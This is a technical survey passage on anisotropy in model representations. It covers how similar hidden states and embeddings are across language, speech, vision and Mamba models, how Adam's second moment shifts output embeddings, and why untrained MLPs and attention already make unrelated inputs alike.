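BERT, which uses bidirectional attention, is less anisotropic than GPT-2 in Ethayarajh's data. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, therefore expected bidirectional attention to make a decoder more isotropic. They compared Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a pruned version of Llama 2, with a variant that can attend to later tokens and has had extra training at filling in masked ones. The average similarity between random target words from a word-meaning dataset was higher in the bidirectional variant at every layer. The paper's conclusion states the opposite, but its introduction and results section both report an increase. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of bidirectional attention from that of the extra training.

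Feng and colleagues also tested two versions of the same two-sided model, each given a further round of contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. The unsupervised version, which matches each sentence with itself, had lower similarity, and its average similarity tended to fall in the later layers. The supervised version had the highest similarity of all. The choice of training objective can therefore greatly raise or lower anisotropy without a change in architecture.

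### Are rare subwords the only cause?

If anisotropy came only from the loss pushing on the embeddings of rare subwords, models that don't rely on a subword vocabulary should largely escape it. Godey and colleagues tested this prediction on five models:

- CharacterBERT builds a vector for each word from its characters and predicts whole words.
- CANINE-s reads characters and predicts subwords.
- CANINE-c reads characters and predicts characters.
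- MANTa-LM reads and predicts bytes, which it groups into longer units by a learned segmentation.
- ByT5 is a version of the encoder-decoder T5 that reads and predicts bytes.

None of these models looks up input vectors in a subword table. CharacterBERT and CANINE-s still predict from a vocabulary with rare items, so the loss could shift their output embeddings. The other three are therefore a stronger test of whether rare items cause anisotropy.

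All five models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. CANINE-c, MANTa-LM and ByT5 seemed more anisotropic than the two models with word or subword targets. ByT5's decoder was extremely anisotropic, like T5's.

This is good evidence that rare subwords are not the only cause, though they may still contribute in subword models. A byte vocabulary also has some rare items. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and a model that can output them will push their scores down throughout training. These bytes could play the role of rare tokens, but we would then need to explain why 13 unused bytes have at least as strong an effect as thousands of rare subwords.

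### Speech and images

Godey and colleagues extended the survey to speech models, which take audio rather than words as input. They ran wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper on recordings from Common Voice, and every layer of every model had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2.

Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, report a single anisotropy value, 0.46, for XLSR-53, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model. They sampled 1,000 pairs of vectors from 1,000 Spanish recordings, with each vector covering about a fiftieth of a second. Their formula is one minus the cosine, which would make the average similarity 0.54, but they interpret values close to 1 as highly anisotropic, which fits a plain cosine of 0.46. Under either reading, the common and individual parts of the vectors are about equally long. Their comparison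 of pairs from the same recording with pairs from different recordings is more informative. The two distributions were similar, so averaging within one input can't explain the similarity.

The clearest exceptions were among vision models. Godey and colleagues tested four vision Transformers on ImageNet. MiT was close to isotropic, ViT had a low average cosine similarity in all its layers, and BEiT and DeiT had significant anisotropy in some layers.

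They also tested five networks that they class as convolutional, after flattening the feature maps into vectors. EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, VAN and CvT were close to isotropic, but ResNet-50 was anisotropic in its early layers and became more isotropic with depth. Each of its blocks ends by replacing negative numbers with zero, so the cosine between two outputs can't be negative. This probably explains at least part of ResNet-50's positive average cosine.

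Two Transformers, CvT and MiT, are isotropic even though they use attention, so attention does not always produce anisotropy. Both also use convolutions, which perhaps counteract whatever aligns the vectors in other Transformers, but two models are too few to tell.

Godey and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as another partial explanation. It subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, which directly removes a common component. They note that it can't be the only factor, because ConvNeXt is isotropic without it. And ResNet-50 is anisotropic even though it has batch normalisation.

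### Models without attention

Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent state. At each position $t$, a layer updates the state $h_t$ from an input $u_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

The matrices in a Mamba layer depend on the input, so the layer can keep some information and let other information fade. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) used Mamba-130M to turn each sentence into a single vector and found an average cosine of 0.9999 between vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.000044 over 1,000 pairs.

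This extreme value comes from vectors that summarise whole sentences, not from ordinary hidden states. Each sentence was summarised by either the recurrent state after the last token or the output at the end of each block of 32 tokens. Most sentences in the similarity test fit into one block, so the second method often compares the outputs at two full stops.

Averaging the outputs over all tokens gave less consistent results. On ten sentences about unrelated topics, the averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.453, compared with 0.9999 for the recurrent state. On 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a standard similarity benchmark, the averaged outputs reached 0.9966. The many paraphrases in STS-B can't explain this difference, because with an average of 0.9966, at most 0.6% of the pairs can have a cosine of 0.453 or less. On the same benchmark, averaged vectors from RoBERTa, a Transformer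 of about the same size, had an average cosine of 0.9839. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that Mamba's averaged outputs are unusually anisotropic.

The recurrent state is extremely aligned even without attention. Wagh and Singh hypothesize that this happens because $A_t$ lets old content decay slowly while $B_t$ writes new content in much the same direction for every input. They leave the analysis of these matrices to future work.

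Mamba's closest counterpart to a Transformer's hidden state is the running total that passes from layer to layer, and it is less anisotropic. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) measured this total on about 500,000 tokens of web text. Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B spread their variance far more evenly than the Transformers Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, in which one direction dominates. In Jamba2, which mixes attention and Mamba layers, the share of variance along the leading direction rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take this as strong evidence that attention is the main cause of anisotropy.

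The pattern in Jamba2 is more persuasive than a comparison between separate models, because the training data and the rest of the network are the same for both kinds of layer. It is less clear what the pattern implies about average cosine. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report IsoScore, an effective rank and the leading direction's share of the variance, but IsoScore and the variance share ignore the common component. A few very long vectors could also create a dominant direction in the variance. The results are also puzzling because, according to the paper's text, IsoScore rises after attention layers, which would ordinarily mean a more even spread, while the other two measures indicate the opposite. The experiment supports a role for attention in concentrating the variance, but it doesn't show whether attention also makes unrelated tokens point the same way.

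### Does similarity follow the length of the mean?

Godey and colleagues also tested the models in this survey for drift, using Spearman's rank correlation between $\lVert\bar x\rVert$ and average cosine across layers. Most subword models passed, with a p-value below 0.05. The models that failed were GPT-2, HuBERT, Whisper-base, CANINE-c, MANTa-base and most of the convolutional networks.

A model can fail this test and still have a common component, because $\lVert\bar x\rVert$ is an absolute length and average cosine is a relative measure. Suppose that the common and individual parts are equally long and both double in length at every layer. The average cosine then stays at 0.50, while the mean becomes 2,048 times as long over twelve layers. Tiny fluctuations determine how the layers rank by cosine, so the test will usually find no relation, even though the common component accounts for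 half of every token's squared length.

Passing the test doesn't clearly support drift either. Godey and colleagues plot only p-values, and in the usual two-sided test a perfectly reversed ranking is as significant as a perfect match. If the individual parts grow faster than the common part, the mean gets longer while the cosine falls, and the model still passes.

A rank correlation across twelve layers must be at least about 0.59 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and one across six models must be at least about 0.89. In Shravan's table of embeddings, which covers six models, the rank correlation between the length of the mean and the average cosine is 0.60, which is not significant even though the relation is real. Most of the mismatch between the two rankings comes from GPT-OSS-120B, whose embeddings are very long.

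The results for images are particularly hard to use because two versions of the same work contradict each other. The 2023 version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, reports that drift could explain the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not that of vision Transformers. The 2024 version reports the reverse.

Replacing $\lVert\bar x\rVert$ with the mean-norm ratio would remove the problem of scale, but we would then learn almost nothing from the test, because that ratio and the average cosine measure nearly the same thing when the vectors have similar lengths. Tracking the common and individual parts of the vectors separately from layer to layer would be more useful, because it could distinguish drift from contraction.

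## Does next-token training push token embeddings in a common direction?

The oldest explanation of anisotropy is that the training loss keeps pushing most output embeddings in the same direction. This does happen in most models, though the optimizer contributes at least as much as the loss. It is much less certain that the push affects the hidden states, and there is a good argument that it has almost no effect on them in many current models.

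### The gradient of one output embedding

Suppose that a model has read some text, that its final hidden state is $h$, and that the next token is $t$. With output embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_V$, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_t=-u_t\cdot h+\log\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}.$$

The second term has derivative $p_i h$ with respect to $u_i$. The first term contributes $-h$, but only to the embedding of the true token. Therefore

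$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=(p_i-y_i)\,h,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient. The embedding of the true token moves by $\eta(1-p_t)h$, towards the hidden state. Every other embedding moves by $-\eta p_i h$, away from the hidden state and in proportion to the token's predicted probability. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one embedding moves towards $h$ and 49,999 move away from it.

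### Rare tokens and the narrow cone

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, based an explanation on this asymmetry. They trained a standard Transformer to translate English into German and projected its embeddings onto a plane. The embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and almost all pairs had a positive cosine. The vectors of word2vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, were spread around the origin, and so were the output weights of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The digit classifier has no rare classes, since its ten digits appear about equally often. But it also differs from a translation model in nearly every other way, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

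One proposed explanation is that training pushes the embeddings of rare words away from the same hidden states, so they end up in the same region. A word that makes up a millionth of the text is the right answer at one position in a million and a wrong answer at all the others. At each of those other positions, training pushes the word's embedding away from the hidden state.

Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for a token that never occurs in the training data. If all other parameters are fixed, the token's embedding $w$ has to minimise

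$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\big(e^{w\cdot h_i}+C_i\big),$$

where $h_1,\dots,h_M$ are the hidden states and $C_i$ collects the terms of the other tokens. Each term shrinks as $w\cdot h_i$ falls. If some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state, $w$ can lower the loss forever by moving along $v$. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states doesn't contain the origin, which means that they all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin.

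Gao and colleagues extended the result to tokens that are merely rare by showing that the few sentences containing such a token can't move the optimum far. Their bound assumes that the loss on all the other sentences is strongly convex in $w$. A loss that keeps falling along $v$ isn't strongly convex, so the bound requires adding a term to the loss, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

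Do all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane? Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation practically guarantees it. Before the learned scale and shift, the coordinates of a normalised vector sum to zero. Dividing each coordinate of the output by its scale $\gamma_k$ and adding up therefore gives

$$\sum_k\frac{h_k}{\gamma_k}=\sum_k\frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every hidden state, so unless it is zero, all the hidden states lie on a plane that does not pass through the origin.

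The argument is correct, but its condition can hold even when the hidden states are barely aligned. Suppose that every $\gamma_k$ is 1, that the 768 coordinates of $\beta$ are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the normalised vectors are otherwise evenly spread. The condition then holds, but the average cosine similarity of the hidden states is only about 0.01. The argument does not apply to models whose final normalisation has no shift, which include most recent ones.

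The condition may hold for other reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, found that it almost always held in practice, even without layer normalisation. In their recurrent language models, two final hidden states almost always had a positive dot product. If every pair does, the negative of any hidden state is the kind of direction the proof requires.

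Gao and colleagues explain why token embeddings become similar in a model whose final hidden states already have a common component, but not where that component comes from. The average push on the embedding of an absent token is the mean of $-p_w(h_i)\,h_i$, where $p_w(h_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the token in context $i$. If that probability doesn't vary much between contexts, the push is proportional to $-\bar h$, the negative of the mean hidden state. If $\bar h$ were zero, the pushes from different contexts would largely cancel.

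### A cone or a drift?

In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) disputed the claim that token embeddings occupy a narrow cone. They argued that the embeddings drift together in common directions because, at every training step, all of them except the true token's receive a gradient in the same direction. They found that a simple transformation restores isotropy, and later papers describe the embeddings as near-isotropic once the mean is subtracted.

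A round cloud of embeddings far from the origin looks like a narrow cone from there, so the two pictures are closer than they sound. If the common part of each vector is three times as long as the individual part, every vector lies about 18 degrees from the mean. The disagreement still matters because a round cloud keeps all the differences between tokens, and subtracting the common part undoes the drift. However, as Rudman and colleagues objected, the isotropy score that Biś and colleagues used is weak evidence of a round shape.

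### The updates sum to zero

The trouble with the drift account is that it counts directions and ignores sizes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, added up the gradients over the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=\Big(\sum_i p_i-\sum_i y_i\Big)h=(1-1)\,h=0.$$

The correct token's output embedding moves a long way towards $h$, thousands of others move a little way in the opposite direction, and these movements sum to exactly zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean output embedding unchanged. Momentum does too, because it uses a running average of past gradients, and an average of gradients that each sum to zero across the vocabulary also sums to zero.

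A fixed mean doesn't quite rule out anisotropy. If 90% of the embeddings moved one unit in some direction and the other 10% moved nine units the opposite way, the mean would not change. But if these movements were large enough to dominate the embeddings, the average cosine would be about $(0.9-0.1)^2=0.64$. The rare-token explanation could still hold in this form, but it would require the embeddings of rare tokens to move far. Under plain gradient descent they hardly move, because each step away from $h$ is proportional to $p_i$, which is tiny.

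### What Adam changes

The standard optimizer for language models is Adam, often in a variant called AdamW, and almost nobody uses plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient ($m$, the first moment) and squared gradient ($v$, the second moment), and moves the parameter by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt v$. Parameters with small gradients therefore take larger steps than they would under plain gradient descent.

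Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moment for output embeddings during the training of three models and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85 for a linear fit. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its updates are scaled up by a factor of about 100 relative to the other's.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with frequencies in the ratio 16:4:1. In some context, the model predicts them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first one is correct. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent moves their embeddings by $+0.3h$, $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$, which sum to zero. Adam divides by the square roots of the second moments, which are in the ratio 4:2:1. Dividing by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives

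$$+0.375h-0.5h-0.5h=-0.625h.$$

The mean embedding has moved away from the hidden state. (The example uses the gradient of a single step in place of the running average.)

One step can mislead, though. If the rarest token had been the correct one, the same division would have given $+3.125h$, and with the second token it would have given $+0.625h$. Weighting the three outcomes by the predicted probabilities gives

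$$0.7(-0.625)+0.2(0.625)+0.1(3.125)=0.$$

So unequal scaling can produce a steady drift only if the model's predictions are inaccurate or the scales change.

Early in training, a model gives all tokens about the same probability, which is far too high for rare tokens. In the three-token example, the predictions are 1/3 each while the true frequencies are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21, so the average gradient descent updates are $+0.43h$, $-0.14h$ and $-0.29h$. After Adam's scaling, they sum to $-1.25h$. If the hidden states have a common component, these updates accumulate along it.

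Later on, changing scales can have a similar effect. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) points out that a rare token's second moment is largest just after the token has appeared and then decays. The optimizer therefore divides the step towards $h$ by a large number and many of the steps away from it by small ones. Kar solved a simplified case with no hidden states and a single learned logit per token, trained with RMSProp, a relative of Adam without momentum. The token appears at regular intervals. If it appears once per averaging period of the second moment, its predicted probability settles at 77% of its true frequency. If it appears once every ten periods, the probability settles at 3% of the true frequency, and lowering the learning rate doesn't help in either case.

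How many tokens this affects depends on the batch size. With batches of about 100,000 tokens and the averaging period that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used, only tokens rarer than about one in two million appear less than once per period. Kar's bias also differs from the common shift, because it changes the predictions and remains when the mean is subtracted. When Kar let tokens appear at random, the bias for very rare tokens was larger than the formula predicts.

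Kar also derived an exact expression for the drift. In each coordinate, one step changes the mean embedding by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(d_i,m_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the factor that the optimizer applies to token $i$, and the covariance runs over the vocabulary. If all tokens have the same factor, the covariance is zero and the mean stays fixed. To check this, Kar trained a softmax classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occur. Gradient descent and the optimizers Muon and Shampoo moved the mean by no more than rounding error. Adam moved it by 0.66 and Lion by 0.36. Muon has become a common choice for the hidden layers of language models, but Kar notes that developers usually keep AdamW for the output layer, so the output embeddings of those models can still drift.

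### Coupled Adam

If the separate second moments cause the drift, giving every token the same one should remove it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimizer for the embeddings. The smaller models followed GPT-2, and they trained three for each combination of size (125, 355 or 760 million parameters) and amount of web text (5, 10 or 20 billion tokens) with each optimizer. They trained the larger models, which resembled Llama, only once each. All the models tied their input and output embeddings.

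Each cell in the table gives the value for standard Adam and then for Coupled Adam.

| Parameters, training tokens | Mean-norm ratio | Partition-function score | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
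| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

This is strong evidence that Adam's second moment causes most of the shift in the embeddings. The change was large in every pair, and in the 125M models the partition-function score of 0.83 rules out the balanced arrangement with 90% of embeddings on one side. Gradient descent with momentum, which has no second moment, kept the mean embedding even closer to the origin. After 20 billion tokens, the mean's length was 0.01, compared with 0.11 for Coupled Adam and 2.14 for standard Adam.

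The lengths of the embeddings also fit the rare-token account. In the 125M models trained on 20 billion tokens, length and token frequency had a correlation of −0.66 under standard Adam, so rare tokens tended to have longer embeddings, as we would expect if they had drifted furthest. Under Coupled Adam, the correlation was +0.77.

The mean-norm ratio is the safer of the two isotropy measures here. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the embeddings' learning rate nearly sixfold in one variant, the partition-function score fell from 0.83 to 0.01, while the ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the drop in the score must therefore come from longer embeddings.

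Squaring the ratio gives a rough average cosine of 0.67 for the 125M model with standard Adam, but 0.16 to 0.20 for the four larger ones. Shravan measured a similarly low value, 0.13, for Llama-3.2-1B, which also ties its embeddings.

Coupled Adam left a small shift in the larger models, and the shift grew with more training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes it, but they leave testing this to future work. In a tied model, each embedding also receives a gradient through its role as an input, and these gradients need not sum to zero.

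### Subtracting the mean during training

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, removed the shift more directly. They wanted to prevent a training failure in which the logits, the scores $u_i\cdot h$ of the vocabulary items, grow until the loss diverges. The mean logit is $\mu\cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the mean output embedding, so a large $\mu$ aligned with the hidden states makes all the logits large. One of their two remedies subtracts $\mu$ from every output embedding after each training step, and the other adds a penalty of $10^{-4}\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to the loss.

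They trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates, with and without weight tying. At high learning rates, the mean embedding grew long in the unmodified models, and training often diverged. Both remedies prevented this. For the largest untied model, the loss averaged 0.41 above its best value across the seven learning rates without a remedy, and 0.06 above it with either one.

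It is odd that this works at all. Adding the same vector $c$ to every output embedding raises every logit by $c\cdot h$, and the softmax cancels it. The gradient that the rest of the network receives doesn't change either:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)(u_i+c)=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,u_i+c\underbrace{\sum_i(p_i-y_i)}_{0}.$$

In an untied model, then, the mean embedding could drift any distance without changing any prediction. Kar makes this point, as do Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Both add that this requires exact arithmetic and no weight decay. Adding a loss term that depends on the size of the logits would also break the invariance.

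Chen and colleagues trace the failures to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and ten equal to 128. The top token should have a probability of 0.142, but bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091. The format could have represented the difference of 0.5 if the logits had been near zero.

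Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the output layer in a model with 28 million parameters. With AdamW, the logits grew at every precision. Training failed earliest when the output layer used only 16-bit numbers, failed later when it mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and stayed stable when it used only 32-bit numbers. Training can therefore be stable despite a large drift, as long as the numbers are precise enough.

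### Does the shift reach the hidden states?

The same invariance rules out the most obvious way a shift common to all output embeddings could move the hidden states. If a model doesn't tie its weights, such a shift has no effect on $\partial L/\partial h$, apart from rounding errors and terms such as weight decay.

This applies to many current models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma among the models that tie their input and output embeddings, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and all the Pythia models among those that don't. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. Yet Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 between the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, which a common shift of the output embeddings can't explain.

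In a tied model, the output embeddings are also the input embeddings, so a shift $\mu$ adds the same vector to the input at every position, and the residual connections carry it upwards unless a sublayer removes it. Lopardo and colleagues showed that the output side largely shapes a tied matrix. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after fitting a linear map between the embedding matrices. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output embeddings and 0.53 with its input embeddings. When they scaled up the gradients from the input side during training, the tied matrix became less like an output matrix, which supports the view that output-side gradients cause the resemblance.

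These similarities compare each token's vector in one matrix with the same token's vector in another, so they don't measure the component that all vectors within a matrix share. If that component is large in both matrices, it could produce part of the similarity, because the fitted map can align one matrix's mean vector with the other's.

Tying also affects the early layers. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each layer to predict the model's final output. At the input layer, the probe's error was 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. However, the two versions of OLMo-1B had different training data, and the probe's error doesn't measure whether the hidden states point in similar directions.

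There are two reasons to doubt that the tied path explains much of the similarity in deeper layers. First, the shift is fairly small in the larger models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained. It corresponds to an average cosine of at most 0.2, whereas Holmström and colleagues found averages above 0.85 halfway through every model they tested, so the later layers would have to amplify the shift a great deal. Second, the average cosine could be lower over running text than over the vocabulary, because common tokens make up most of the text and seem to have drifted least.

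The direction of the shift is also a problem for this explanation. If rare tokens move away from the hidden states, $\mu$ points roughly opposite to the mean of the final hidden states. In a tied model, the layers would then have to reverse the common component between input and output rather than pass it on. The final normalisation complicates this, because it rescales each coordinate of the hidden states before the comparison with $\mu$.

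The gradient on $h$ offers another possibility, one that doesn't depend on a common shift. Gradient descent moves $h$ by $\eta\sum_i(y_i-p_i)\,u_i$, towards the true token's embedding and away from the average of the embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. In the three-token example, with uniform predictions, the average push at the start of training is

$$0.43u_1-0.14u_2-0.29u_3.$$

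A model without an output bias needs some way to give common tokens higher scores in every context. The easiest way is for all its final hidden states to share a component that points towards the embeddings of common tokens and away from those of rare ones.

This would give the final hidden states a common component in both tied and untied models, and it doesn't require Adam. But the push fades once the average predictions match the token frequencies, and the formula doesn't determine how the gradient affects hidden states in earlier layers. The push also seems likely to matter less when all tokens are about equally common, yet Godey and colleagues found clear anisotropy in models that predict characters or bytes.

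Stollenwerk and colleagues measured the cosine between the mean embedding $\mu$ and the final hidden states $h$, and found it clearly different from zero in the runs that diverged. This implies that the hidden states have something in common, because if their average cosine with any fixed vector is $a$, the average cosine among them is at least about $a^2$. The clearest results come from untied models, where $\mu$ can't push $h$, so the more natural reading is that the hidden states already had a common component and Adam made the embeddings drift along it.

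Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk reported the isotropy of the embeddings but not of the hidden states. Their pairs of models would be well suited to testing whether tied weights carry the embeddings' common direction into the hidden states. Both models in a pair have tied weights and the same training data, but the mean embedding is close to the origin in the Coupled Adam model and far from it in the other. If tied weights have this effect, the average cosine between hidden states should be lower in the Coupled Adam model, especially in the first few layers.

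## Are hidden states already alike before training?

If hidden states are alike before the first training step, the training loss can't fully explain the similarity. In untrained models built like GPT-2, unrelated inputs have similar hidden states, with an average cosine of nearly 0.5. The MLPs create a common component because the average output of their activation function isn't zero, and attention amplifies this component. The effect seems to be much weaker in models built like Llama, and the evidence that it lasts through training is limited.

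### Random inputs and random weights

Li and colleagues tested an untrained model the size of the smallest GPT-2. They gave it 2,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with each token chosen uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and compared the hidden states at the last position of different sequences. Even with untrained weights and random inputs, the average cosine similarity was well above zero and rose with depth.

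The common direction also affects the predictions. If predictions were spread evenly over about 50,000 tokens, each token would be predicted 0.002% of the time. The small model's most common prediction accounted for 2.6% to 6.75% of the sequences, depending on the random seed and the sequence length, and that of a model with 1.2 billion parameters accounted for up to 10.2%. The most commonly predicted token changed with the seed. In 76 of 100 untrained models, it was the token that scored highest against the average direction of the final hidden states.

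To find the source, Li and colleagues removed either the attention sublayers or the MLPs from a 12-layer model. They also replaced the token embeddings with random vectors, so that no two sequences could share a token. The last column expresses each similarity as the ratio of the common part's length to the individual part's length.

| Untrained model | Average cosine between sequences | Common part / individual part |
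|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| MLPs only | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The value for attention alone is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attention therefore doesn't create similarity between sequences on its own, but it nearly doubles the similarity that the MLPs create.

### Why an MLP makes unrelated inputs alike

An MLP without a residual connection or normalisation computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$, where $\phi(u)=\max(0,u)$ is the ReLU activation. If the weights are random, the coordinates of $W_1x$ for a random input are normally distributed around zero. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, so its output averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ if the coordinates have variance 1. Every input therefore produces the vector $(0.40,\dots,0.40)$ plus a part specific to that input. $W_2$ maps this shared vector to a random direction that is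 the same for every input.

For two independent inputs, the cosine between the outputs is the squared mean of the activation divided by its mean square:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)^2]}=\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx0.32.$$

Li and colleagues prove that this is the expected similarity after one very wide layer, and that every further layer raises it. If the inputs to a layer have similarity $\rho$, the outputs have similarity

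$$g(\rho)=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+(\pi-\arccos\rho)\,\rho\Big).$$

From a starting value of zero, this gives 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, 0.68 after four and about 0.90 after twelve, and it approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

Unlike ReLU, tanh is symmetric, with $\tanh(-u)=-\tanh(u)$. Its positive and negative outputs cancel on average, so there is no shared vector, and the expected similarity of independent inputs stays at zero through any number of layers. In Li and colleagues' simulations, similarity rose quickly with ReLU and stayed near zero with tanh. The ReLU curve fell again in the deepest layers, which they attribute to the vectors shrinking towards zero. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so shrinking could lower it only through the limits of computer arithmetic.

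The effect also appears outside Transformers. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) ran pictures of cats and dogs through untrained convolutional networks. A network with ReLU and max pooling usually assigned nearly all the pictures to one class, while a network with tanh and average pooling most often split them evenly. Depth strengthened the bias but didn't create it, and adding an offset to ReLU greatly reduced it.

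### Why layer normalisation matters for GELU

GPT-2 uses GELU rather than ReLU. It is defined as $\phi(u)=u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Near zero,

$$\phi(u)\approx\frac u2+\frac{u^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The first term is symmetric, so only the squared term gives the output a non-zero mean. When the inputs are tiny, the squared term is negligible and GELU is almost linear.

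Layer normalisation makes the inputs large enough for the squared term to matter. Li and colleagues drew the weights of $W_1$ with a standard deviation of 0.02. A normalised vector has 768 coordinates with a typical size of 1, so the coordinates of $W_1x$ have a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{768}\approx0.55$. Without normalisation, the coordinates of $x$ have a standard deviation of 0.02, which reduces that of $W_1x$ to 0.011. Dividing the squared mean of GELU by its mean square, as before, gives a similarity of 0.11 after one layer with normalisation and 0.00008 without it.

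Residual connections slow the growth in similarity because each MLP adds its output to the running total instead of replacing it. Using the weight scales from Li and colleagues and GPT-2's usual MLP width of 3,072, we calculate a similarity of about 0.24 after twelve layers. Li and colleagues measured 0.25, so GELU's asymmetry is enough to account for the MLP-only result.

With the same weight scale, the effect is larger in wider models. At a width of 2,048, the coordinates of $W_1x$ have a standard deviation of 0.91, and a single layer produces a similarity of 0.17. This may be one reason the 1.2-billion-parameter model had stronger preferences, though it also had twice as many layers.

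### How attention amplifies the common part

Attention averages vectors much as pooling does, but with unequal weights $a_j$. If each vector again has a common part of length $m$ and an independent individual part of length $s$, the common part passes through at full length, while the individual parts shrink to a squared length of $Ys^2$, where $Y=\sum_j a_j^2$. Two outputs from different sequences therefore have a similarity of

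$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+Ys^2}.$$

$Y$ is 1 when a single position gets all the weight and $1/T$ when $T$ positions share it equally. The value and output matrices also rotate the vectors, but in the same way for every sequence, so the angles between them stay roughly the same.

Attention is close to flat in an untrained model. With Li and colleagues' initial weights, the attention scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so a typical attention weight is within about a third of the average. If perfectly flat attention follows one ReLU layer, then $m^2=1/\pi$, $s^2=1-1/\pi$ and $Y=1/T$, and the formula becomes Li and colleagues' result

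$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}.$$

For $T=128$, this is 0.98. A second ReLU layer in place of the attention layer gives only 0.49, and their simulations matched both values.

The full model reaches only 0.46 because residual connections add attention's output, which is nearly the same for every token, to a running total that still contains each token's individual part. Including flat attention in the twelve-layer calculation raises its result from 0.24 to 0.49, slightly above the measured 0.46.

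If $m=0$, the similarity between sequences is zero whatever the attention weights are. This is why the similarity stayed at 0.0001 for the attention-only model in the ablation.

### Similarity within a sequence

Attention alone does make tokens alike, but only within a sequence. Two positions in the same sequence average the same vectors, so their outputs share some of the individual parts. If the positions have attention weights $a_j$ and $b_j$, with the same $Y$, the similarity of their outputs is

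$$\frac{m^2+Os^2}{m^2+Ys^2},\qquad O=\sum_j a_jb_j.$$

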